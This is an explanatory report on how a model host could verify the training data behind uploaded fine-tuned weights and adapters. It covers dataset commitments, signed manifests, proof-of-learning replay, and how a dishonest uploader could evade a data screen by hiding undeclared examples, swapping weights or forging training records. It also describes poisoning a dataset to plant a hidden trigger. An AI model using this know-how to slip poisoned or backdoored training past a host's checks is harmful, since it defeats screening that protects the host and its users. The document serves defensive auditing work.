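# Proving which data uploaded model weights were trained on

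## Why a host would ask where uploaded weights came from

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its example text well. Fine-tuning continues training a published model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, such as customer-service transcripts or court filings. Several companies, called hosts, store customers' fine-tuned models and run them on request. A host that does the fine-tuning itself can look through the examples before it starts, but one that receives finished weights has only a file of numbers and the customer's claims about their provenance, meaning the base model, data and procedure that produced them. Proof of training data would give the host evidence it can check.

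### Two routes to a served model

Fine-tuning every weight of a model takes a great deal of memory: about 60 gigabytes on the graphics processor for a Llama model of seven billion weights, according to Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*. Hence the popularity of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model frozen and trains a small add-on. Take a layer whose weights form a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices beside it, A with d rows and r columns and B with r rows and k columns, and the layer then computes with

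W′ = W + AB

instead of W. The number r, the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers and leaves 16.8 million alone. The thin matrices for all the chosen layers make up the adapter. It cannot run without its base model, but training one brings the memory for the same Llama model down to 16 gigabytes, or to 6 if the trainer also compresses the base model to 4 bits per weight.

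On the hosted route, the customer sends examples and the host trains the model on them. Microsoft screens the file as the customer imports it. If the file contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails with a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. If the file passes, Microsoft tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test after training, in 13 categories; OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its answers fail in any one of them. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the company keeps rejecting clean files as unsafe without explaining what triggers the block. A customer may therefore have innocent reasons to train elsewhere. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users.

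Customers who upload weights can train them anywhere. Together AI accepts an adapter "whether or not you trained it on Together AI", and accepts whole fine-tuned models too. Its documentation describes checks on the file format and on whether the adapter fits the base model, but none on the training data. Cloudflare asks for a weights file and a configuration file, and sets a limit of 300 megabytes. W&B also lets customers bring their own adapters, and DeepInfra's *LoRA Adapters* lists the steps for loading one from Hugging Face, a public repository of models.

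A customer who uploads weights skips the data screen. The host can still test the model's answers, but only on prompts it thinks to try. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, cite an experiment in which changing 0.01% of an image-caption dataset was enough to make a model return a chosen caption for a chosen picture. To catch this by testing the model, a host would have to try that picture, whereas a host screening the data would at least have the altered captions in front of it.

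Suppose an uploader submits a LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) and declares a dataset of 51,200 examples. The uploader says training ran for one epoch, a single pass through the data, in batches of 64. With one step per batch, that makes 800 steps. At each step, the training program calculates how to change the adapter's weights to make the 64 examples more likely, averages over the batch, and adjusts the weights slightly. In a dataset of this size, 0.01% is about five examples.

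### What the finished weights give away

The adapter file contains the names and sizes of its matrices and the numbers in them, but no list of training examples. The numbers are the starting values plus the sum of 800 small updates, each averaged over 64 examples, and the individual updates can't be determined from their sum. Different batches can even produce almost the same update. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used this ambiguity in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*. For at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST and 87.8% in CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, they could write a training log that leads to nearly the same model without that image. Their models were small classifiers and the method failed on unusual images, so the percentages may not carry over to an 8-billion-parameter language model, but different training data can still lead to nearly the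 same weights in such a model.

The host's remaining option is a statistical test called membership inference, which uses access to a model to judge whether a given record was in its training data. The test relies on a model's tendency to fit the examples it saw in training a little better than similar ones it did not see. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied it as a threat to privacy, using classifiers from the commercial services of Google and Amazon. A host could use the same test for auditing, and would have the candidate text, the fine-tuned model and the base model for comparison, which the better versions of the test need.

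*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes one of the strongest recent versions. The method uses only the positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is wrong, and compares the log-probability of the correct token before and after fine-tuning. The score is the sum of all the rises divided by the sum of all the falls. Training on a text raises the probability of its tokens even where the model still ranks another token higher, so a high score suggests that the model was trained on the text.

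This test found 99.0% of the training texts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fully fine-tuned on news prose, while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. With a LoRA adapter trained on the same data, it found 17.6%. For adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model, the size in the example, it found between 3.3% of the training texts (Enron emails) and 46.4% (medical abstracts). These models were trained for three epochs, and training texts are harder to detect after only one. In one fully fine-tuned model, the test found 54.1% after the first epoch and 90.2% after the third.

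Larger datasets also weaken the signal. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random outside text, so 0.5 is guesswork. For an adapter on a smaller model, Ilić and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.87 with 10,000 training texts to 0.80 with 50,000 and 0.72 with 250,000. Ran and colleagues tried fifteen tests on Llama-2 adapters after three epochs, and the best AUC was 0.72 to 0.78, depending on the dataset. The most careful comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (2026), covers full training runs rather than adapters. Shi, Xiang and colleagues matched outside texts to training texts in wording and, where they could, in date and quality. The best of their 18 tests averaged 0.68 across the OLMo 2 models, and scores shifted by up to 0.42 when they deliberately spoiled the match.

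However, a weak test gives stronger evidence when it is run on many examples. If the 17.6% rate held in the example, a host that tested all 51,200 declared examples would get about 9,000 flags if the uploader had trained on them and about 500 if not. That would be respectable evidence that the adapter was trained on the declared data, provided the host knew the false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know this rate for a production model. Estimating it requires training models on everything except the disputed record and measuring how often the test still flags that record. An adapter takes little enough compute to retrain, but the host would also need any training data the uploader had not declared.

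They do allow exceptions, and a host could use one. Suppose the host inserts a random nine-digit number into the dataset while screening it, and later ranks that number against the billion possible ones by how well the adapted model predicts each. If the uploader never trained on the number, the chance that it ranks first is at most one in a billion. (In general, the chance that it ranks among the top k of n candidates is at most k/n.) Chan and colleagues propose something similar for a public trust that would license training data, but they note that a developer could get around it by training on other data as well as the marked data.

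No membership test closes that gap, because a test needs a record to check and the host does not have the records that the uploader kept back. The count of 9,000 flags would be nearly the same if the uploader had added 100 examples to the declared 51,200. Those 100 examples may well matter, since OpenAI reports improvements from fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. A host might also be unable to tell a screened example from a version that the uploader reworded after the screen, because membership tests often flag close neighbors of a training record along with the record itself (Rezaei and Liu, 2022, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*).

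### The claim and its four links

Screening a dataset does not help if the developer trained on a different one, a point that Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, make about regulation. The uploader has to prove something about how the weights came to be:

- final weights = Train(base model, dataset, settings, randomness);
- the dataset passed the host's screen;
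- the served file is those final weights.

The settings include the batch size, the adapter's rank and the learning rate, which scales each weight update. The randomness includes the order of the examples and the adapter's starting values. Without a record of it, even a rerun with the same data and settings would produce different weights. The claim covers only the model's origin, so a certified model may still behave badly.

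Attempts to prove which data a model was trained on use a few tools from cryptography and hardware security. A digest is a short string, often 256 bits, that a hash function computes from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the digest, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest. A commitment is a published value, in the simplest case a digest, that fixes data so that its owner cannot swap it later. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key made a statement, but not that the statement is true. In an attestation, a piece of hardware signs a statement about which software ran on it and what the inputs and outputs were.

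The claim depends on linking the screen to the dataset, the dataset to the training run, the run to the weights, and the weights to the served file. Without the first link, the uploader can show the host one file and train on another. To prevent this, the host keeps the digest of the 51,200 examples it screened, and any later evidence about the run must refer to that digest.

Tying the dataset to the run is harder, because the proof must show that the 800 steps used the declared examples and that nothing else shaped the adapter. Chan and colleagues worry about a developer who trains first on private data and then on the approved data. With an adapter, the developer would hide the first run in the starting values. Trainers normally set one of the two thin matrices to zero, so that AB is zero and the adapter has no effect at first. If AB starts at any other value, the adapter may already contain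 the results of undeclared training, and a correct proof of the 800 steps would not rule that out.

An uploader could also carry out the declared run, record it accurately, then train a different adapter in private and submit that one. Because the record is accurate, the host has to compare its final weights with the file it received to catch the substitution.

A developer could still switch the weights after the file is checked and before it is served. Chan and colleagues considered this a serious difficulty, because a developer that deploys on its own machines can run whatever it likes. When a cloud company runs the model, they suggest that the company compare hashes and refuse to deploy a file that does not match. A host of uploaded weights already runs the model, so it can make this check, but it has to be careful about what it compares. Together AI can deploy an adapter merged into its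 base model, which produces new weights with a new digest, so the host itself must vouch for the merge. According to Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters*, customers have to edit the configuration file before uploading it. That file also sets how strongly the adapter affects the base model, so if the host checks only the digest of the weights file, part of the model's behavior could change without the host detecting it.

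Most of the methods that might supply these links were developed for other problems. Kong and colleagues recount that proof-of-learning, which checks a log of training by rerunning some of its steps, began as a way to establish who owns a model and to check training that one party does for another. Chan and colleagues wanted to use it to enforce data licenses, and Reuel and colleagues discuss attestation as a way for developers and cloud companies to show what their chips have computed. Using these methods to check an uploader's account is new, and the uploader is better equipped to cheat than the model thief in an ownership dispute, because the uploader did train the model and has the data, intermediate weights and machines used to do it.

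## Committing to a dataset and signing the training record

The simplest way to document a training run is to sign a list of the digests of all its inputs and outputs. The uploader also has to commit to the dataset before training starts, so that the host can screen the same data that later appears on the list.

### Fixing and screening the dataset

One digest of the whole dataset would reveal any change to it, but checking that digest takes the whole dataset. A Merkle tree is a tree of digests that allows checks on single records. For four records, r1 to r4, and a hash function H, it looks like this:

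```
                  root = H(h12, h34)
                 /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)          h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /          \             /          \
  h1 = H(r1)   h2 = H(r2)   h3 = H(r3)   h4 = H(r4)
```

The uploader hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs until one digest is left. This digest, called the root, is the commitment. If an auditor who has the root wants to check whether r3 was in the dataset, the uploader sends r3 and two digests, h4 (the hash of r4) and h12 (the hash of h1 and h2). The auditor hashes r3 to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root. If the uploader has changed even one character of r3, the result will not match unless the uploader has found two inputs with the same digest, which is infeasible.

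Doubling the dataset adds only one digest to this proof. For the 51,200 examples in the earlier case, a proof needs at most 16 digests, or 512 bytes. If the records are short, an auditor who receives h4 could work out r4 by hashing guesses until one matches, so the uploader should add a random string to each record before hashing it.

A membership proof shows that r3 is in the dataset, but not what else is. The host should therefore compute the root itself, from the complete set of records it screens. It then signs a statement containing the root, the verdict, the date and the version of the screen. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, has a name for statements of this kind: property claims, in which an identified party vouches that an item has some property. With the signed root on file, the host can delete the data and still recognize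 the dataset later. (An uploader who refuses to show the host any data would need the screen to run inside protected hardware.)

### Recording the run

After training, the software writes a manifest, a structured list of the run's inputs and outputs. A ready-made format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for documenting how someone built a piece of software. Its main fields carry over to fine-tuning fairly well:

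| Field | Contents for the example adapter |
|---|---|
| buildType | The procedure: LoRA fine-tuning |
| externalParameters | Rank, learning rate, batch size of 64, one epoch, random seed |
| resolvedDependencies | Merkle root of the dataset; digests of the base model, the training code and the adapter's starting values |
| builder | The platform that ran the training and filled in the manifest |
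| subject | Digests of the finished weights file and configuration file |

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose also recording software library versions, the accelerator chip type, the start and end times, and a checksum of the training log.

The software then signs the manifest. Anyone who steals an ordinary signing key can sign in the owner's name for as long as the key remains valid. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the signing program creates a key in memory and obtains a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the signer's login identity. It signs the file while the certificate is valid and stores the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log.

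Rekor is a transparency log, so its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones unnoticed. Such logs are usually Merkle trees too, with signing events in place of training examples, and the proof that the log contains an entry works like the check on r3. If the operator changed an old entry, the log would no longer match the roots it published earlier. According to Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide*, Rekor stores the manifest's digest, the signature and the certificate, but not the manifest itself. The public can therefore see who signed a manifest but not what it contains, and the uploader has to keep the manifest and send it to the host.

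When the adapter arrives, the host can run four checks:

1. The signature is valid, the log contains it, and the signer is the customer.
2. The dataset's root is one that the host itself signed with a passing verdict.
3. The base model's digest matches the one its publisher gives.
4. The files the host received have the digests listed under "subject".

Tan and colleagues propose a similar gate that would allow, quarantine or block each model. Their position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

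### Where the digests stop matching

An honest uploader can easily fail these checks, because training programs rarely read the data in the form the host screened. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAL\*M* that the program usually normalizes the text, cuts or joins records, converts them to tokens, removes corrupted ones, and then samples the rest in random order. Each step changes the bytes and therefore the digest, so the digest of the tokenized file has no visible connection to the root the host signed.

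The remedy is to record each transformation separately. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, records the digests of each step's inputs and outputs. It also puts the hash of each step's record into the next one, so the records form a chain. In the example, the chain would run from the screened text to the tokenized file, the filtered file, the shuffled file and the adapter.

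The host can check the early part of this chain itself. Tokenizing a text gives the same result every time, and so does shuffling with a known seed, so a host that still has the screened data can repeat both and compare digests. Filtering needs closer scrutiny because it can change what the model learns. If an uploader removed every example in which the assistant refuses a request, the host would still have screened every remaining record, but it might not have approved the set as a whole.

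Chantasantitam and colleagues address the shuffling problem with a hash that gives the same value whatever the order of the records. But anyone who later wants to rerun the training will need the order, so the manifest has to include it.

An uploader could also train on anything, then assemble 51,200 harmless examples, submit them to the host's screen, and write a manifest that pairs them with the finished adapter. The log would show that the root existed by a certain date, but not when training began, because the uploader enters the start time in the manifest. The log therefore cannot establish that the root was committed before training, and even an early root does not prove that the later training used it. The host could issue a random seed with its verdict and require the uploader to train with it, but this helps only if someone checks that the run depended on the seed.

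The host also has to compare the base model's digest with the one from its publisher. Suppose someone has planted hidden behavior in a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the uploader fine-tunes that copy, perhaps unknowingly. The manifest accurately lists the copy's digest, and every signature is valid. SLSA by itself doesn't catch this, because it rates a product independently of the components that went into it. Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature whenever the model goes into another training run, and some publishers make this easy. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

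The comparison matters most when a customer uploads a whole fine-tuned model, since the hidden behavior may survive in the uploaded weights. With an adapter, the host supplies its own clean copy of the base model, though the altered copy still influenced every update to the adapter. A mismatch can also be innocent, since compressing the base model before training changes its digest. The host then needs a record of the compression, or has to repeat it.

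### What the existing tools cover

Tools for signing finished models are the most developed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of its signing library in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format that June. The signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes, and stores the signed list in a separate file. The list can include the configuration file's hash, which lets the host detect whether a customer has changed the adapter's strength after signing.

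This covers the link from the weights to the served file, provided that the host checks the hashes again just before loading the model, as the Coalition for Secure AI advises, but it does not cover the training. Maruseac and colleagues named training data sources as something to add later, and the Coalition's paper, from September 2025, still describes signed provenance as a feature of future releases. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's repository of models and datasets, in which the site signs each model during the upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. Users can then tell which account a model came from, but the record starts only when the file reaches the site, so it does not cover how the model was trained.

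SLSA manifests can describe the two links in the middle, from the dataset to the run and from the run to the weights. They use a general format for signed statements from a project named in-toto, which a host could also use for its screening verdict, covering the link from the screen to the dataset. How much a SLSA manifest is worth depends on who fills it in. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels:

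- At level 1 a manifest exists, but it is "trivial to bypass or forge".
- At level 2 a hosted platform generates the manifest and signs it.
- At level 3 the platform also keeps the signing key out of reach of the customer's own code.

An uploader that trains on its own machines cannot get past level 1. An uploader that rents a training service could reach level 2 or 3, and the host would then trust the service instead of the uploader.

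Even a valid level 3 manifest can omit some of the training data. The platform must record all the parameters a customer sets, but SLSA requires only "best effort" in listing the files a run uses. If the training script downloads 100 extra examples halfway through, the platform could issue a valid manifest that omits them. To rule this out, the host would have to read the script, or the platform would have to block the script's network access.

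SLSA was designed for ordinary software, and Tan and colleagues criticize SLSA and Sigstore for largely overlooking where training data comes from. Little had changed by October 2026, when OpenSSF (2026) listed a conference talk whose abstract describes AI models as still outside SLSA, in-toto and similar frameworks. The speaker proposed combining several existing tools, using adapters to connect them.

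Atlas is the most complete attempt. It covers the links from the dataset to the run and from the run to the weights, and its users can check a model again at deployment. It does not screen content, so the host's verdict would have to be added to the chain as a separate record. Unlike SLSA, Atlas also guards against producers who deliberately misstate what they used. It runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Software in that environment records the inputs and signs the result with a key generated there. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the small language model BERT and one for a model that ranks search results, and it added less than 8% overhead to training. They note that supporting graphics processors was still difficult.

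The tool that Intel Labs distributes offers weaker evidence unless the user turns on the hardware protection. In version 0.3.0, that protection is optional, users create and hold their own signing keys, and they link a dataset to a model by typing a command. Without the hardware, the only evidence that the weights came from that dataset is the user's statement. Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI* also describes the code as unstable and not meant for production.

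### Valid signatures on false statements

Suppose the uploader trains on the 51,200 screened examples and 100 others, but signs a manifest that lists only the screened ones. All four of the host's checks still pass, because the signature is genuine, the host approved that root, the base model is the publisher's, and the files match. More hashing would not help, because the host cannot tell from two digests whether one file came from training on the other. The host knows firsthand that it screened this dataset and is serving these weights. Its only evidence that training on the dataset produced the weights is the uploader's signature, which shows who made that claim and that nobody has altered it since.

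The tools have this limitation because their makers designed them to protect an honest producer and its customers from outsiders who tamper with the product before it reaches the customers. SLSA explicitly excludes organizations that make malicious software on purpose. Google's guarantee is based on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy, but an uploader trying to evade a data screen controls that infrastructure.

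Supporters of signed records can reply that signing a false record still has consequences. The Coalition for Secure AI expects users to decide first whether they trust the signer, and to withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. Similarly, SLSA's documentation says that level 2 should deter people who face legal or financial risk. A business that has a contract with the host would be signing a specific false claim, and it could not later replace the manifest with a more convenient one, because the log holds the digest of the original.

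The company would also have trouble claiming that someone else had signed from a stolen account if it had monitored the signatures made in its name and raised no objection for months. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts people to new signatures in their name.

Manifests also help a host trace bad data. If someone discovers that a widely used dataset contains poisoned records, the host can search its manifests for the dataset's digest and suspend every adapter whose manifest lists it. Without manifests, the host would have to ask each customer. The host can also stop accepting manifests from a signer who has lied and take down the models that came with them, although the log entries will remain.

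These are good reasons to require signed manifests from customers who have a reputation to protect, or who might make mistakes or unknowingly use a tampered base model. They apply much less to someone who signs with an email account opened for the purpose, so a host would have to tie each signer to a verified business or person. Nobody can be held liable until the lie is discovered, and membership tests cannot reveal it here. But a manifest commits the uploader to one exact account of the run, including the data order, settings and seed, and the host can test that account by repeating some of the training.

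## Proof-of-learning: checking training by replaying it

Rerunning all 800 steps to compare the result with the uploaded adapter would take the host as much computation as the original training. The results often wouldn't match even for honest uploaders, because rounding differences between machines build up over a long run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed rerunning only short stretches, each starting from weights that the trainer saved along the way. They intended the method for ownership disputes and outsourced training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already outlined a way to recheck selected stretches against hashed training data, but later replay schemes mostly build on Jia and colleagues' version.

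### The record and the check

The trainer keeps a record with four parts:

- **Checkpoints:** the weights after every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval.
- **Data indices:** a list of the examples in each batch, in the order of training.
- **Data signatures:** a hash of each batch, so that the trainer cannot substitute other examples later.
- **Auxiliary settings:** the learning rate, the optimizer (the rule that turns each batch's calculations into weight changes), the model's architecture and so on.

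The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it. Without encryption, a thief could copy the record along with the model.

With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the record of the example adapter would divide the run into 80 stretches. The host can check part of it without any replay. The 800 batches should contain each of the 51,200 screened examples exactly once, and every example should fit the Merkle root that the host signed. (The original scheme hashes the batches but has no screen to connect them to, so the host would have to add this.)

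The replay itself works as follows:

1. Check that the starting weights are legitimate.
2. Measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and pick the Q largest of these updates in every epoch. The verifier chooses Q.
3. For each pick, load the checkpoint W(t) at the start of the stretch, check the hashes of the next k batches, and train on them with the recorded settings. The result is W′(t+k).
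4. Compare W′(t+k) with the recorded checkpoint W(t+k). If the distance between them is greater than a threshold δ (delta), reject the record.

The distance is usually Euclidean: subtract the two sets of weights, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

Step 1 matters because a trainer could otherwise start from someone else's finished model and record only a few steps of further training. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so Jia and colleagues test statistically whether the initial weights fit the declared distribution. In their experiments, the test detected previous training after an average of seven steps in one network and a single step in another. If training began from an existing model, the trainer must also supply a proof for that model.

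A host can be stricter with an adapter by regenerating the random thin matrix from the recorded seed and checking that the other matrix is zero. The digest check already covers the base model.

### Why an honest replay misses slightly

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding drops each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A graphics processor may split a long sum into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that the same training run can therefore repeat exactly on one processor but give different results on another model of processor.

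Math libraries choose different routines for different chips, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), and the matrix units in successive generations of NVIDIA chips also round differently. A host whose chips differ from the uploader's would almost never reproduce a checkpoint exactly, so it would reject nearly every uploader if δ were zero.

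The differences also grow, because each step starts from the slightly different weights that the last one produced. Jia and colleagues model each step as adding a little independent noise. In this model, the run's entropy, a measure of how many paths it could take, grows linearly with the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows roughly exponentially. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing a single bit of the starting weights can lead to a vastly different final model. Starting each replay from a recorded checkpoint lets the differences grow for only k steps.

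Jia and colleagues measured the effect on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each network trained on 50,000 images for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. They divided the replay error by the distance between two independently trained networks, so an error near 1 means the replay is no closer to the original than an unrelated network. For ResNet-20, replaying single steps gave an error of 0.001, while replaying the whole run gave 0.96, even with the same starting weights and batches.

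The software's deterministic mode reduced the full-run error to 0.57, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The mode did not help with ResNet-50. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) has since reproduced 2,100 steps of adapter training exactly on matching hardware and software.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to lie between two measured distances:

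largest honest replay error < δ < d_ref

Here d_ref is the distance between two models trained on the same data with the same architecture, but with different starting weights and batch orders. If δ is below the replay error, honest trainers fail. If δ is close to d_ref, a trainer could put an unrelated model's weights in the record and pass. Jia and colleagues say in a blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), that they set δ about 100 times smaller than d_ref.

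A host would have to measure both distances again for fine-tuning. Two full fine-tuning runs start from the same base model and may not move far from it, so d_ref could be much smaller than for networks trained from scratch, leaving a narrower range for δ. With adapters, d_ref could be misleadingly large, because one of the thin matrices starts out random and two adapters with different seeds are far apart before any training. If the host set δ as a fraction of d_ref, it might accept a large change in what the adapter learned. The distance the weights moved during the stretch is a safer yardstick, and *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses it for its replays.

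The right threshold also depends on k. Longer stretches accumulate more honest error, so δ has to rise, and a dishonest trainer gets more room. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured this with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They set a distance threshold from honest replays on different graphics processors, then let an attacker distort each update as much as the threshold allowed. The attacker wanted to change the model's answers in 100 cases where it had only narrowly preferred the right one:

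| Steps between checkpoints | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 400 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 100% |

This is a good reason to save checkpoints often. The attacker chose easy targets, but a customer who wants to plant a particular behavior can also choose easy targets.

Even at a fixed k, the honest error varies during a run, so a single δ that accepts every honest step is looser than necessary for most of them. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) prove in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a smallest workable threshold exists for each step, but finding it remains an open problem.

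### Checking only the largest updates

Replaying every stretch would take as much compute as training. The verifier instead picks Q stretches of k steps per epoch, so it reruns Q × k of the epoch's S steps. For the example adapter, with Q = 5 and k = 10, that is 50 of the 800 steps, or about 6%.

This saving conflicts with the saving on storage. Jia and colleagues point out that trainers often save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so a proof with k = S needs no extra storage, and the replay error stays well below that of a full rerun. But each epoch then has only one update to pick, and replaying it means repeating the whole epoch, so a verifier that checks every epoch has to repeat the entire run.

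The verifier chooses the largest updates because honest training moves in small steps, while a forged record is likely to contain a jump. Suppose a thief fine-tunes a stolen model for one epoch, briefly trains a new network from random weights, and joins the two records. Both parts are genuine, and the only false update is the one that turns the new network into the stolen model. When Jia and colleagues built such a record, the jump was about as large as d_ref and far larger than any honest update. With a checkpoint at every step and Q = 1, the verifier finds the jump by replaying 200 steps. If it picked 200 steps at random, it would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

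They also considered two ways to avoid the jump:

- **Running training backward.** The thief starts from the stolen weights and repeatedly solves for earlier weights that would have led to them. This takes at least one ordinary training calculation per step, and on LeNet5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, it took more than ten times as many calculations as training forward. Taking bigger backward steps made the errors grow quickly. On ResNet-20 the replay error was 0.048, against 0.001 for honest single steps, and the starting weights did not pass the test for randomness. Jia and colleagues conjecture that going backward is never cheaper than training, but they have no proof.
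- **Steering toward the stolen weights.** The thief adds a term to the training objective that pulls a new network toward the stolen one. The record would then have to include this unusual objective, and the verifier accepts only standard ones.

They acknowledged one weakness. A forger who knows Q can make Q genuine but very large updates in every epoch, and the verifier will check those and miss the false one. They suggested raising Q, also checking some randomly chosen updates, or testing the model's accuracy during the run. Others soon found forgeries that took less computation, and Fang and colleagues made the large-update attack work in practice.

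In all these tests, the forger was a thief without the original checkpoints or batch order. An uploader has both and may not need a jump. Suppose the uploader trains on 100 undeclared examples in two extra steps between steps 700 and 710, and leaves those steps out of the record. Replaying that stretch should produce visibly different weights, but the host would first have to choose it for replay. Trainers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, so 12 late steps could easily change the weights less than 10 early ones.

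Xia and colleagues have some evidence on how well update size helps to find tampered steps. They tampered with five steps in each of six fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, then ranked all the steps by update size and the change in the model's error. The top 15% contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. A random 15% would have contained about two of each kind. They did not test training on undeclared examples, but those updates would probably be of ordinary size and therefore hard to find this way.

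### How much the uploader has to store

Jia and colleagues estimate the size of a proof as the number of checkpoints times the size of the weights. This is too low for a language model, because the weights alone are not enough to resume training. AdamW, a common optimizer for these models, keeps two running averages for every trained weight, one of its recent gradients (the calculated directions of change) and one of their squares. Without these averages, the host's next step would differ from the uploader's. Xia and colleagues save both averages, along with the state of the random number generator and the positions in the data and the learning-rate schedule. These last three items take up very little space compared with the averages.

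A rank-16 adapter covering all the main matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 42 million weights. In 32-bit form each number takes 4 bytes, so the storage comes to:

- per checkpoint: 42 million × 3 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 0.5 GB;
- for 80 checkpoints: 80 × 0.5 GB ≈ 40 GB.

The finished adapter takes 0.17 GB in the same form. The record is about 240 times as large but still fits on an ordinary laptop. For full fine-tuning of all 8 billion weights, a checkpoint takes 96 GB and the record takes about 7.7 TB, which is a serious burden for a run of only 800 steps.

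Jia and colleagues halved their storage by saving weights in 16-bit form, which added very little error. Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage further. For a run of a million steps with 25 million trained weights, Su and colleagues calculate that saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from about 100 TB to 50 GB. But at that interval, their attacker changed every targeted answer when the check used a plain distance threshold.

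The uploader also has to send much of the record to the host. To find the largest updates, the host needs the weights from every checkpoint, about 13 GB for the adapter. It needs the optimizer's averages only for the stretches it replays.

### What the host has to see

To replay training steps, the verifier needs the actual examples, not just their hashes. Jia and colleagues let a trainer publish hashes first and reveal batches only when the verifier asks for them. This keeps most of the data private if the run is short. In the example, replaying 50 steps would reveal 3,200 of the 51,200 examples. Over many epochs, the verifier would see nearly all the data because the batches change each epoch. With 200 epochs of 390 steps and 10 steps replayed in each epoch, the verifier would expect to see more than 99% of the data.

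A host that screens the dataset has already seen all of it, so replay reveals no new examples. But for the replay, the host has to keep the data after screening it, or request the relevant batches again and check them against the root.

The uploader must also disclose the checkpoints and settings. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which adapts proof-of-learning to rules on large training runs, assumes that developers will be unwilling to reveal their data, weights or settings. An uploader has already handed over the final weights, but the host would also learn from the record how to produce them. For private data, Jia and colleagues suggest multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. This requires more computation.

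## How training records have been forged

Jia and colleagues tested proof-of-learning against thieves who want to avoid paying to train a model. They counted a forgery as a success only if it cost less than honest training, because anyone willing to pay that much could train a model instead. Much of the later work on forged records uses the same rule.

An uploader already has the real record of the run. The forged one has to list only screened examples, but the uploader can use a lot of compute to make it. The example adapter takes 800 steps to train, so the uploader could train it many times while looking for a record that passes.

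*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of adversary. A company that has to prove it removed someone's data from a model could leave the model unchanged and hand over a training record with the data edited out. Unlike a thief, who has to invent a whole training run, the company only has to edit the steps that used the data.

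### Which defenses still work

Researchers have given several reasons why forging a record should be hard. Most of them apply only to thieves:

| Why forging should be hard | Against a thief | Against an uploader |
|---|---|---|
| It costs more than training | Wrong for some forgeries | Irrelevant, since the uploader can pay |
| A new run never ends at the same weights | Experiments support it | Irrelevant, since the uploader has the original run |
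| False updates are unusually large | Wrong if the forger knows how many updates the host checks | Wrong, since undeclared training takes ordinary steps |
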